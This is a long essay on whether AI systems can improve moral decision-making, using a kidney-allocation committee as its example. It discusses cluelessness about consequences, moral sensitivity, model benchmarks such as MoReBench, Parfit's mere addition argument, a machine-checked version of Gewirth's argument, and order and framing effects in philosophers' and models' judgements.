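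Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates conditional questions (what will happen if a condition holds?) from causal ones (what difference would the condition make?). AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute's researchers tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the post thought that AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can't rerun a patient's treatment in this way, but a randomised trial can estimate the treatment's average effect across many patients.

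So the machine does have an advantage on the factual part of a moral question, but researchers have measured it mostly on questions only loosely similar to the committee's.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

The estimates of 20 and 12 life-years also leave out nearly everything the committee's choice will cause. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this problem to object to consequentialism. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's story of Richard, a bandit in what is now southern Germany a century before the birth of Jesus. On a compassionate whim, Richard spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman concludes that people are clueless about whether their actions do more good than harm overall, because the unforeseeable effects may be far larger than the foreseeable ones.

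Much smaller acts have the same feature. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them conceive a child that day, and the delay very likely changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show why the distant effects probably won't cancel out. If each of many independent effects is equally likely to be good or bad, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number. Suppose the choice between A and B has 10,000 such effects, each worth one life-year for better or worse. The total will on average be about 80 life-years away from zero, while the patients' own gains differ by 8. Greaves accepts that, for any two actions, nobody can be much more than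 50% confident about which will have the better consequences over the whole of history.

She argues that people still have guidance, because they can choose the action with the higher expected value, which weights each possible outcome by how likely they think it is. For every story in which saving A leads to a dictator two centuries from now, there is an equally plausible one in which saving B does. Both should get equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the 8 life-years still count in favour of saving A.

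Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The rule contradicts itself when applied without restriction. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the probability of red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that the contradiction refutes only the unrestricted rule. Everyone relies on some version of it when they expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time, and so do statisticians who start analysing a medical trial from a neutral assumption. Greaves's reply seems right for the dictator stories, which mirror each other almost exactly.

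She is more worried about cases where the considerations don't mirror each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Preventing children's deaths also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this effect is good and that it is bad, with no obvious way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. A hospital could face it when setting a policy. A rule that passes over heavy drinkers might persuade some people to drink less but lead others to hide their drinking from their doctors, and nobody has reason to assume the two effects are the same size. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

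One way to represent complex cluelessness is to give the hospital a range of probability estimates that its evidence allows. Suppose the rule gains life-years on some of these estimates and loses them on others. A permissive standard forbids an option only if some alternative does better on every estimate, so the hospital may adopt the rule or reject it. A strict standard forbids an option if an alternative does better on even one estimate, so both choices are forbidden. Greaves discusses both standards and the sceptical response that a rational person would settle on one set of probabilities and act on it.

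Better prediction would help most with complex cluelessness. A machine that could work out how many patients hide their drinking might narrow the range of estimates until they all favoured the same policy. It could help less with the bednets, because even an exact forecast of the future population would leave open whether a larger population is better, which is partly a moral question.

Prediction would also have to reach much further. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters could predict events 60 days away. Even 300 days is very short compared with the centuries between Richard and Hitler. Researchers can't wait fifty years to score a fifty-year forecast. They could ask a machine to "predict" events that have already happened, but it may have learned the outcomes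 in training, which is one reason Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting based on such tests.

A machine that could predict further ahead might not bring the committee steadily closer to the option with the best consequences overall. If later effects are as large as Greaves thinks, a fifty-year forecast could favour A, a two-hundred-year forecast could favour B, and a still longer one could reverse the verdict again. Better prediction would still improve the decision in the ordinary sense, because the committee would be acting on more of the relevant evidence.

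There may also be a limit that no amount of intelligence could remove. Shiller argues that if chance events are common, most acts barely change the probabilities of distant outcomes, much as shuffling a deck makes it irrelevant which card was on top. On that view, Richard's mercy may hardly have changed the probability that someone like Hitler would come to power. This would make cluelessness less troubling, but even a perfect reasoner could give only probabilities for the distant future. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, questions whether it even makes sense to talk about an action's long-run consequences without a startling assumption about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. A machine can't discover how the next thousand years would go if B got the kidney unless there is a fact about it.

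## Noticing what matters in a situation

Even the best forecaster can't help until somebody has thought of the question. The kidney case has avoided this problem so far because its table lists only five facts about each patient, out of everything a hospital knows. A real committee would get two thick files. Patient B's might contain, among routine paperwork, a nurse's note that he missed an earlier offer of a kidney because the letter went to his old address. The note bears on why he has waited so long and whether the hospital has treated him fairly, but a committee that reasoned flawlessly from the table would never consider it.

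Moral sensitivity is the ability to tell the morally relevant features of a situation from the irrelevant ones. People can fail at this by overlooking a relevant detail, such as a nurse's note, or by being swayed by an irrelevant one, such as a charming photograph of a patient. A fair test of a machine has to cover both kinds of failure.

### Seeing before deciding

Some philosophers think that much of morality lies in how people see a situation before they start to deliberate. Iris Murdoch's best-known example, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar and juvenile but always treats her impeccably. Then it occurs to M that she may be snobbish and jealous, and she looks again. In time she comes to see D as refreshingly simple. M's behaviour hasn't changed, and she had no decision to make,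 but Murdoch thinks she has achieved something morally important. Murdoch calls this patient, fair-minded way of looking "attention", a term she takes from Simone Weil.

Murdoch presents M's new view of D as more accurate than the old one. As *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* points out, this implies that there is a fact about whether D is juvenile or refreshingly simple, and that fact needs explaining. If there is such a fact, noticing belongs to the part of ethics Bostrom calls a cognitive pursuit, even though M doesn't infer her new view from any premises. A machine might have an advantage over M because it wouldn't be jealous over a son, though it may have learned snobbery from human writing.

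Lawrence Blum holds in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that one of the most important moral differences between people is whether they see or miss the moral features of their situations. In one of his examples, two passengers have seats on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with full shopping bags. One passenger is aware only that she is there, while the other sees that she is uncomfortable. The first may have an excellent principle about giving up his seat and may follow it whenever he thinks it applies, but his skill at deliberation doesn't help the woman because he doesn't realise that the principle applies now.

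John McDowell describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. On his view, a kind person sees that her friend needs comforting, without first listing neutral facts and working out which of them call for kindness. He doubts that any set of rules could replace this ability.

A lot seems to depend on what people notice before they deliberate. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, discusses Jonna Vance and Preston Werner's proposal that human attention tends to go to morally relevant properties, which doesn't require a mysterious moral sense. Hutton thinks that attention can't do everything philosophers want from moral perception and that emotions can do some of the rest. A committee member might read the nurse's note, and even remember it, without realising that it matters. Her indignation on Patient B's behalf could make her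 realise it.

### Why a machine might lack this skill

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), Joris Graff draws on McDowell and other philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition to argue that moral sensitivity sets a limit on artificial moral agents, which are systems that make moral decisions on their own. He describes moral sensitivity as a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter, and how, without a set of rules for doing so. He argues that neither of the main ways of building such agents would give them the full skill.

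One way to make a machine reason about ethics is to give it fixed moral rules. Graff thinks such a machine would be too rigid because its designers can't anticipate all the ways situations differ. For example, a system with rules only about age, dependants and waiting time can't take into account a letter that went to the wrong address.

The other way is to let the machine learn from examples of good moral judgement. But any finite set of examples fits more than one pattern. Suppose a committee has always favoured patients who keep their appointments, and these patients also happened to be polite. A machine that learned from its decisions could come to favour politeness. People also generalise from examples, but Graff, following Wittgenstein, thinks they usually do so correctly because they share a "form of life", roughly a common background of needs, reactions and practices. Since a machine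 doesn't share this background, it may generalise in ways that no person would. Graff concludes that artificial agents are unlikely to have full moral competence but may be workable in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less. Organ allocation might be one of these areas, to the extent that the authorities already rank patients by published rules.

Graff's argument against fixed rules is convincing. His argument against learning is harder to assess, because it is stronger against a system trained on a few thousand labelled cases than against a language model, which is trained on an enormous record of how people complain, apologise, make excuses and look after each other. Nobody can tell by argument alone whether that gives it enough of a form of life, but researchers can give a model unfamiliar situations and see what it picks out as important.

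Other writers give different reasons for doubt. Groff and Symons (2023) argue that Aristotle's notion of full moral virtue is hard to capture in a straightforward algorithm. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* examines whether moral sensitivity depends on having a body, with its hormones, feelings and sense of its own internal state, and whether a machine could emulate these. It is probably easier to notice that someone is exhausted if you have been exhausted yourself. But a nurse who has never needed dialysis can learn to recognise what it does to people, partly because they tell her. So lacking an experience seems to make noticing harder but not impossible.

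### Comparing models and people on the same stories

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six language models and a group of lay people on noticing and on what comes after it. Everyone who responded to a vignette had five tasks:

1. List up to five morally relevant features of the situation.
2. Divide 100 points among the features according to their importance.
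3. Give a reason why each feature matters.
4. Say what the character should do.
5. Say what further information might be relevant.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published datasets. One was the case of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford. The researchers recruited 22 people online, who answered three vignettes each. For each vignette, the researchers picked the best human answer, favouring extensive and persuasive justifications, but took each model's first answer. They showed pairs of answers to 590 lay assessors, who chose the better answer on each of the five tasks.

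To turn these choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests by estimating a strength β for each. They set the strength of the lay people's answers at 0, so the probability that an assessor would prefer a language model's answer to theirs is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which is an even chance when β is 0. GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33 at identifying features, which means that an assessor would prefer its list to the human list about 58% of the time.

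No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task in this experiment, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. But Kilov and colleagues suspected that the vignettes had made it too easy to notice what mattered. People who write vignettes leave out details that don't matter, use words like "steal" and "lie" that make clear what is at stake, and finish with an explicit dilemma. The models might also have seen the published vignettes in training.

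The second experiment therefore used 12 new stories. Kilov and colleagues took them from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove loaded language and mix the relevant features with irrelevant ones. In one story, Ethan works for a cat rescue and visits a family who want to adopt. It has been raining, a train goes by, and boxes cover the floor. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The word "neglect" never appears, so readers have to notice that the children may need help.

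This time the researchers also collected answers from professional moral philosophers, again choosing the best one for each story, and recruited 586 new assessors. The table converts the strengths for the first task into the percentage of contests each competitor would win against the lay people's answers.

| Who listed the relevant features | Published vignettes | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
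| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

Three models were worse than the lay people at finding the relevant features in the new stories, and none was significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighting those features. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons and drawing a conclusion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at identifying what further information would help. The models therefore had trouble finding and weighting the relevant features, but not reasoning from the ones they had listed.

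This result fits Graff's argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose to compare each model's first attempt with the best of four to six lay respondents, so a typical person might have done worse than all six models on both sets of stories. The two experiments also differed in more than their moral cues. The new stories couldn't have appeared in the models' training data, different people wrote the human answers, and most of the assessors lived in North America for the first experiment and in Britain for the second. Any of these changes could account for part of the drop. GPT-4o, which remained competitive on the new stories, had also rewritten them and may have left in the kind of clue it easily detects.

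Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for style. Assessors might have preferred a fluent answer to a perceptive one, or marked an answer down because it sounded like a machine. On average, about 73% of assessors agreed with the majority about which of two answers was better. Guessing would have given a little over 60%, since even random votes produce a majority, so the assessors agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much.

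Kilov and colleagues predicted that philosophers would beat lay people, but the philosophers did no better on any task. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters, or perhaps it does and lay assessors can't tell. If they can't, their votes aren't a reliable guide to the models' sensitivity either, because the votes would reflect which answers lay people find convincing.

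Companies released all six models before the middle of 2025 and have replaced them several times since, so we can infer little from the experiment about how current models would do. It still gives researchers a good reason not to rely on vignettes that already pick out the morally relevant details.

### Checking answers against experts' lists

Researchers can have experts write down in advance what a good analysis should notice, rather than rely on lay assessors. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something critically important. A second expert reviewed each rubric. About 39% of the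 criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations.

A response gets points for meeting a positive criterion or avoiding the fault in a negative one. The number of points is the criterion's weight, ignoring its sign. Suppose a rubric for the kidney case gave +3 for mentioning the waiting list, +2 for questioning the life-year estimates, +1 for mentioning the dependants, and −3 for favouring a patient because of his race. The maximum would be 9 points. An answer that discussed only the waiting list would get 3 points for that and 3 for not favouring anyone because of race, for a score of 6 out of 9, or 67%. Chiu and colleagues used a language model as the judge because there were over 23,000 criteria to check.

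Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. On average it satisfied 53% of the criteria about identifying considerations, ranging from 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for the larger of two Qwen3 models. Experts might not do much better. The researchers asked two groups of experts to write about 500 words of high-quality reasoning on 30 of the dilemmas, with the second group arguing for the opposite conclusions. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, where a perfect response would get 1. Evidently a good moral analysis can leave out much of what another expert would include.

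Response length also affects scores. The largest model in a family never scored highest, possibly because the smaller ones wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria. When Chiu and colleagues corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores are mostly due to how researchers set the task. (Lazar also co-wrote the study by Kilov and colleagues, which was less favourable to the models.) The experts had listed considerations, while the models had written analyses, which shouldn't try to include every consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task. Each model wrote its own rubric for 100 of the dilemmas, and a judge decided whether each of the expert's criteria matched an item in the model's rubric.

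| Model | Score of its open answer | Share of the experts' criteria captured by the model's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The first three were frontier models, among the most capable available, and their rubrics captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the experts had listed. This is good evidence that a model can bring up many considerations that it leaves out of an ordinary answer. A committee could therefore ask a model for a list of considerations before asking for a recommendation.

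It is less clear that the lists measure moral sensitivity. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, with only 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Yet it came within 8 points of Claude Opus 4.6 at writing lists, while falling more than 16 points behind on open answers. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, captured more in its lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge, but it could also mean that the test is too easy.

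The test might be easy because it rewards long lists. Only the experts' criteria count towards the score, so a model loses nothing by adding irrelevant or silly entries, and the instructions told it to write at least 20. But length can't be the whole explanation. In a different sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the experts about 23, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote about 23. If its lists were about as long in the first sample, it captured 83.6% of the experts' criteria without writing more than they did.

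Vague entries are a bigger worry, because the judge might match "considers the effects on everyone involved" to several quite specific criteria. The judge was the same language model that Chiu and colleagues used, and they found that its judgements of open answers matched those of human experts only moderately well. Its lowest score was about 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed criteria and false matches. A useful check would be to score a rubric that a model had written for an unrelated dilemma. If that rubric captured 60% of the experts' criteria, the 89% result would be much less impressive.

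Zhu and Lazar also compared the experts' rubrics with those of 11 models on the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most points that the models lacked. Even in this sample, they counted 5,748 criteria that only a model had and 2,542 that only an expert had. But 2,559 of the models' extra criteria were about practical wisdom or framing, and many of these were instructions for writing a good analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, rather than features of the situation. The counts were about even for consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 criteria that only experts had and 878 that only models had.

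One of the dilemmas concerns a music journalist who has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. The expert pointed out that the other members of the band may be blameless, and that somebody else may write the feature if this journalist refuses. GPT-5.4 missed both of these relevant points, but it raised another relevant point that the expert had not mentioned, which is that the journalist was a lifelong fan and might be biased.

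Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Chiu and colleagues had asked for criteria that most good responses would meet. Zhu and Lazar used one language model to find and rewrite criteria that broke this rule, and another to review the changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score for open answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0%, above Claude Sonnet 4's 84.2%.

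In one case about a patient who is reluctant to take medication, the expert wanted the response to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with no clear way forward. The new criterion requires only that the response address the practical implications of declining. It is fair not to mark an answer down for omitting one particular point. But for Murdoch and Blum, moral sensitivity largely consists in seeing particular points, and if nearly every answer meets a criterion, we can't use it to tell which people or models saw them. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good rubrics for structured dilemmas and still fail in messier settings where it has to discern for itself what matters.

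### Ignoring what doesn't matter

A model that mentioned everything in Patient B's file, including the parking receipt, would mention the nurse's note without showing any sensitivity. A sensitive model also has to keep the receipt from affecting its judgement. People aren't always good at this. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute some of these experiments.

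*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models for the same weakness. The researchers collected short stories and pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. A model might read about a foul smell and then face a choice between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to following a common moral rule and to breaking it.

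Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the rule-following action. The effect was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of choosing it fell by more than 30 percentage points on average, even when one action was clearly better. Yet the same model captured 81.2% of the experts' criteria in Zhu and Lazar's study. A model can apparently list what matters and still have its choice influenced by an irrelevant story.

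But most of this drop had little to do with emotion. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability for Llama 3.2 3B, and the effect of an unpleasant story was not much more than 10 points greater than that of a neutral one in any model. The stories averaged 941 characters and the dilemmas were only a few sentences long, so a weak model may simply have lost track of the question. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

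GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four, was much steadier. Unpleasant stories significantly affected its choices in the clear-cut cases, but in ambiguous dilemmas its choices did not differ significantly from those it made without a story. The stories also made no significant difference when it judged other people's behaviour, either in short everyday situations or in longer conflicts from an internet forum. The smaller models' judgements did shift on these tasks. Unpleasant stories made Qwen3 4B more than 20 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong. Shaw and colleagues found a weakness in small models, but their results give much less reason to expect it in large ones.

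### Noticing without a prompt

In nearly all of this research, the test makes it clear that there is something to notice. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 23 tested moral sensitivity in some form, some only by changing a scenario and checking whether the verdict changed. Three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. By the survey's assessment, only one paper made models find the relevant details in a raw stream of information. It used text adventure games, in which a player reads descriptions of places and events and types what to do next. The other papers used cases that someone had already prepared, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

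Kilov and colleagues used new stories that were less tidy, but they still told the models to expect questions about the moral aspects of a story. Nobody tells the passenger on Blum's train that the woman with the bags raises a moral question, and M had to think of looking again without a prompt.

A better test would give the model ordinary work without mentioning ethics. A hospital could ask it to summarise Patient B's file for the billing department, then check whether it mentions that he lost an earlier offer because of a wrong address. The hospital would also have to count false alarms, because a model that reported a moral problem in every file would never miss one, but the staff would soon stop reading its reports.

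## What logic and consistency can settle

Suppose the committee has found the nurse's note and everything else in the two files that bears on the choice. It still has to reason from those considerations to a verdict. Computers have long been better than people at the logical part of that task. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from formal premises, and similar programs can search the premises for a contradiction. If people disagreed about ethics mainly because they reasoned badly from premises they shared, machines could settle most of their disputes.

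### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually read him as saying that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. For example, "Patient A would gain eight more years than Patient B" doesn't entail "The hospital ought to give A the kidney". The argument is valid only with an added premise such as "The hospital ought to give the kidney to whoever would gain more years".

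In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that this claim is false as it stands. From the factual statement "Patient B has waited longer", we can validly infer "Either Patient B has waited longer or the hospital ought to give A the kidney", because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its parts is. If this mixed statement is a moral one, we have derived a moral statement from a factual one. If it isn't, we can treat it as factual and combine it with another factual statement, "Patient B has not waited longer", to derive the moral statement "The hospital ought to give A the kidney".

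Neither argument would help the committee, though. Someone who accepts the mixed statement only because B has waited longer should give it up when she learns that he hasn't. We could also replace "ought" in the first argument with "refuses", since "Either Patient B has waited longer or the hospital refuses to give A the kidney" follows just as well. The philosopher Charles Pigden used this observation to repair Hume's claim. Roughly, if the premises contain no moral terms, we can replace any moral term in the conclusion with another term of the same grammatical kind without making the argument invalid. The second argument is no exception, because one of its premises already contains an "ought".

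Pigden also points out that this limit applies outside ethics too. Logic can't yield a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, and nobody infers that there are no facts about hedgehogs. So the limit doesn't refute moral realism. But a machine can't deduce who ought to get the kidney from the medical records alone, because it also needs moral premises, and logic can only derive conclusions from those premises, not supply them.

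### The mere addition argument

Logic can also show that several attractive moral claims can't all be true. Derek Parfit gave a famous example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The version below compares three possible worlds. The welfare numbers measure how good each life is for the person who lives it, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
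| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10, and 100 more at 2 | 1,200 | 6 |
| B | 200 people at 7 | 1,400 | 7 |

The first 100 people are exactly as well off in A+ as in A. The extra 100 have lives worth living, and we can suppose they live across an ocean nobody has crossed, so that their existence affects nobody else. A+ therefore seems at least as good as A. If we moved from A+ to B, each of the first 100 people would lose 3 units and each of the others would gain 5. The total and the average would both rise, and everyone would be equally well off, so B seems better than A+. It follows that B is better than A.

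We can then apply the same reasoning to B, adding 200 people at 1.4 and then leveling everyone at 4.9. Each round doubles the population and cuts average welfare by 30%. After 10 rounds there are 102,400 people at about 0.28, and after 20 there are about 105 million people at 0.008. If every step was sound, this last world is better than A, where 100 people have excellent lives. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

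The argument proves that these four claims are inconsistent:

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, produces a world at least as good as the original.
2. Of two worlds with the same number of people, one that has a higher total and perfect equality is better than one with a lower total and inequality.
3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.
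4. A vast population with lives barely worth living is not better than 100 people with excellent lives.

Anyone who believes all four claims has made a mistake, and a computer could confirm this in a fraction of a second. But the proof doesn't show which claim is false, and philosophers disagree about which to reject. Those who rank worlds by total welfare reject the fourth. Those who rank them by average welfare reject the first, because A+ has a lower average than A. They also have to accept that if everyone's life were dreadful, say at −10, adding people who suffered at −9 would improve the world. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned the third claim, which relies on the transitivity of "better than".

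Another way to reject the first claim is to say that a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. Suppose the critical level is 5, and we value a world by subtracting 5 from each life's welfare and adding up the results. Then A is worth 500, A+ is worth 200 and B is worth 400, so A is best. But this view also implies that adding 10 people in torment at −20 is better than adding 100 people at 2, because the first makes a world worse by 250 and the second by 300. A machine could find such consequences faster than philosophers have, but somebody would still have to judge which is the least bad to accept.

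The argument also depends on A+ being "at least as good" as A, rather than merely not worse. These mean the same thing if, of any two worlds, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. But some things may be too different to compare so precisely. The committee might think that neither patient has the stronger claim, and still think so after learning that Patient A would gain an extra month. If the claims had been exactly equal, the extra month would have made Patient A's claim stronger.

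This could block the chain if, for example, one world is better than another only when it has a higher value at every critical level from 0 to 5.

| World | Value if the critical level is 0 | Value if the critical level is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 |
| A+ | 1,200 | 200 |
| B | 1,400 | 400 |

A+ is not worse than A, because it has the higher value at level 0. B is better than A+ at every level. But B is not better than A, because A has the higher value at level 5. So the conclusion doesn't follow from the weaker premise, even though "better than" is still transitive.

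This helps only partly. Suppose we add a million people with a welfare of 0.01 to A in a single step. If adding lives worth living never makes a world worse, the new world is not worse than A. Giving everyone a welfare of 0.02 then raises the total and removes the inequality, so it is an improvement by the second claim. If A were better than this final world, A would also be better than the world before it, which we have already ruled out. So a world of a million people with lives barely worth living is not worse than a world of 100 people with excellent lives. Many people who dislike the original conclusion will dislike this one too.

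### A machine-checked moral argument

A program that translated "not worse" as "at least as good" could produce a valid proof that relies on an assumption nobody meant to make. The same risk arises whenever people translate a moral argument into formal logic, as researchers have done with a much more ambitious argument than Parfit's.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle or contradict herself. Roughly, he asks an agent to reason like this:

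1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
4. I claim this right because I act for purposes, so I have to accept that everyone else who acts for purposes has it too.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It resembles the golden rule and requires people to respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own. If his argument works, the committee has a moral premise that no member can reject without contradicting herself.

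In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encoded Gewirth's argument so that a computer could check it. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a person writes the main steps of a proof and automated provers try to fill in the rest. Isabelle's own logic has no symbol for obligation, so they defined one within it by adapting a logic of conditional obligations, which covers what someone ought to do when some condition holds. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, which presents the work as a case study, reports that the main inferences in the formal proof correspond directly to steps in Gewirth's text.

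The provers also helped to find hidden problems in Gewirth's argument, which philosophers had been discussing for four decades. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes these problems as minor and since repaired. The formalisation established that a repaired version of Gewirth's conclusion follows from a repaired version of his premises.

It didn't establish that the premises are true. Critics of Gewirth have mostly objected to the third step, because a person can need freedom, and want it badly, without thinking that anyone else has a duty to let her have it. Pigden's point gives a general reason to expect a problem like this. Gewirth's conclusion is meant to make a substantive claim about what people ought to do, so some premise or definition in a valid proof must already contain a commitment about what ought to be. A formal proof makes that commitment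 easier to find, but someone who rejects it can accept every inference in the proof and still reject the conclusion.

### How consistent philosophers are

People rarely state their moral views precisely enough for a prover to check, but researchers can test whether people's judgements change for reasons that shouldn't matter. Professional philosophers ought to do well on such a test. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

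Each participant saw two versions of the trolley problem in random order and rated each from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was the switch case from the PhilPapers survey. In the other, a person saves the five either by pushing a hiker in front of the trolley or by dropping someone through a trapdoor into its path.

The order made a large difference to the switch case, whose average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When the switch came first, 24% of participants gave it the same rating as the push, compared with 45% when the push came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that philosophers were less affected than other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally (counting both the push and the trapdoor) was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. For other philosophers, the figures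 were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Wording also affected the answers. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Another scenario had the same structure but involved a nuclear meltdown. In the first scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question. This did not reduce the order effects or the framing effects.

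The order of the trolley cases was random, so some of the philosophers would evidently have answered differently if they had seen the other order. These results don't show that any particular philosopher contradicted herself, because each saw only one order. Part of the cause may be a wish to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned the push may condemn the switch to match, while someone who starts with the switch has no earlier answer to be consistent with.

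The evidence about principles is less clear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers then accepted the doctrine of double effect, here the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of those who saw the switch case first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. The later study found no such effect, with 59% and 62% accepting it, respectively. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that a sufficiently expert philosopher would resist such effects, but they haven't found a level of expertise that makes a difference.

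### How consistent language models are

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models did worse than people in some ways, even though models don't get tired or embarrassed about changing their minds. They gave 22 dilemmas to four models and to 285 Americans from a representative sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group.

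In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A preference for inaction needn't be inconsistent, because many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. But Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models leaned towards doing nothing whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

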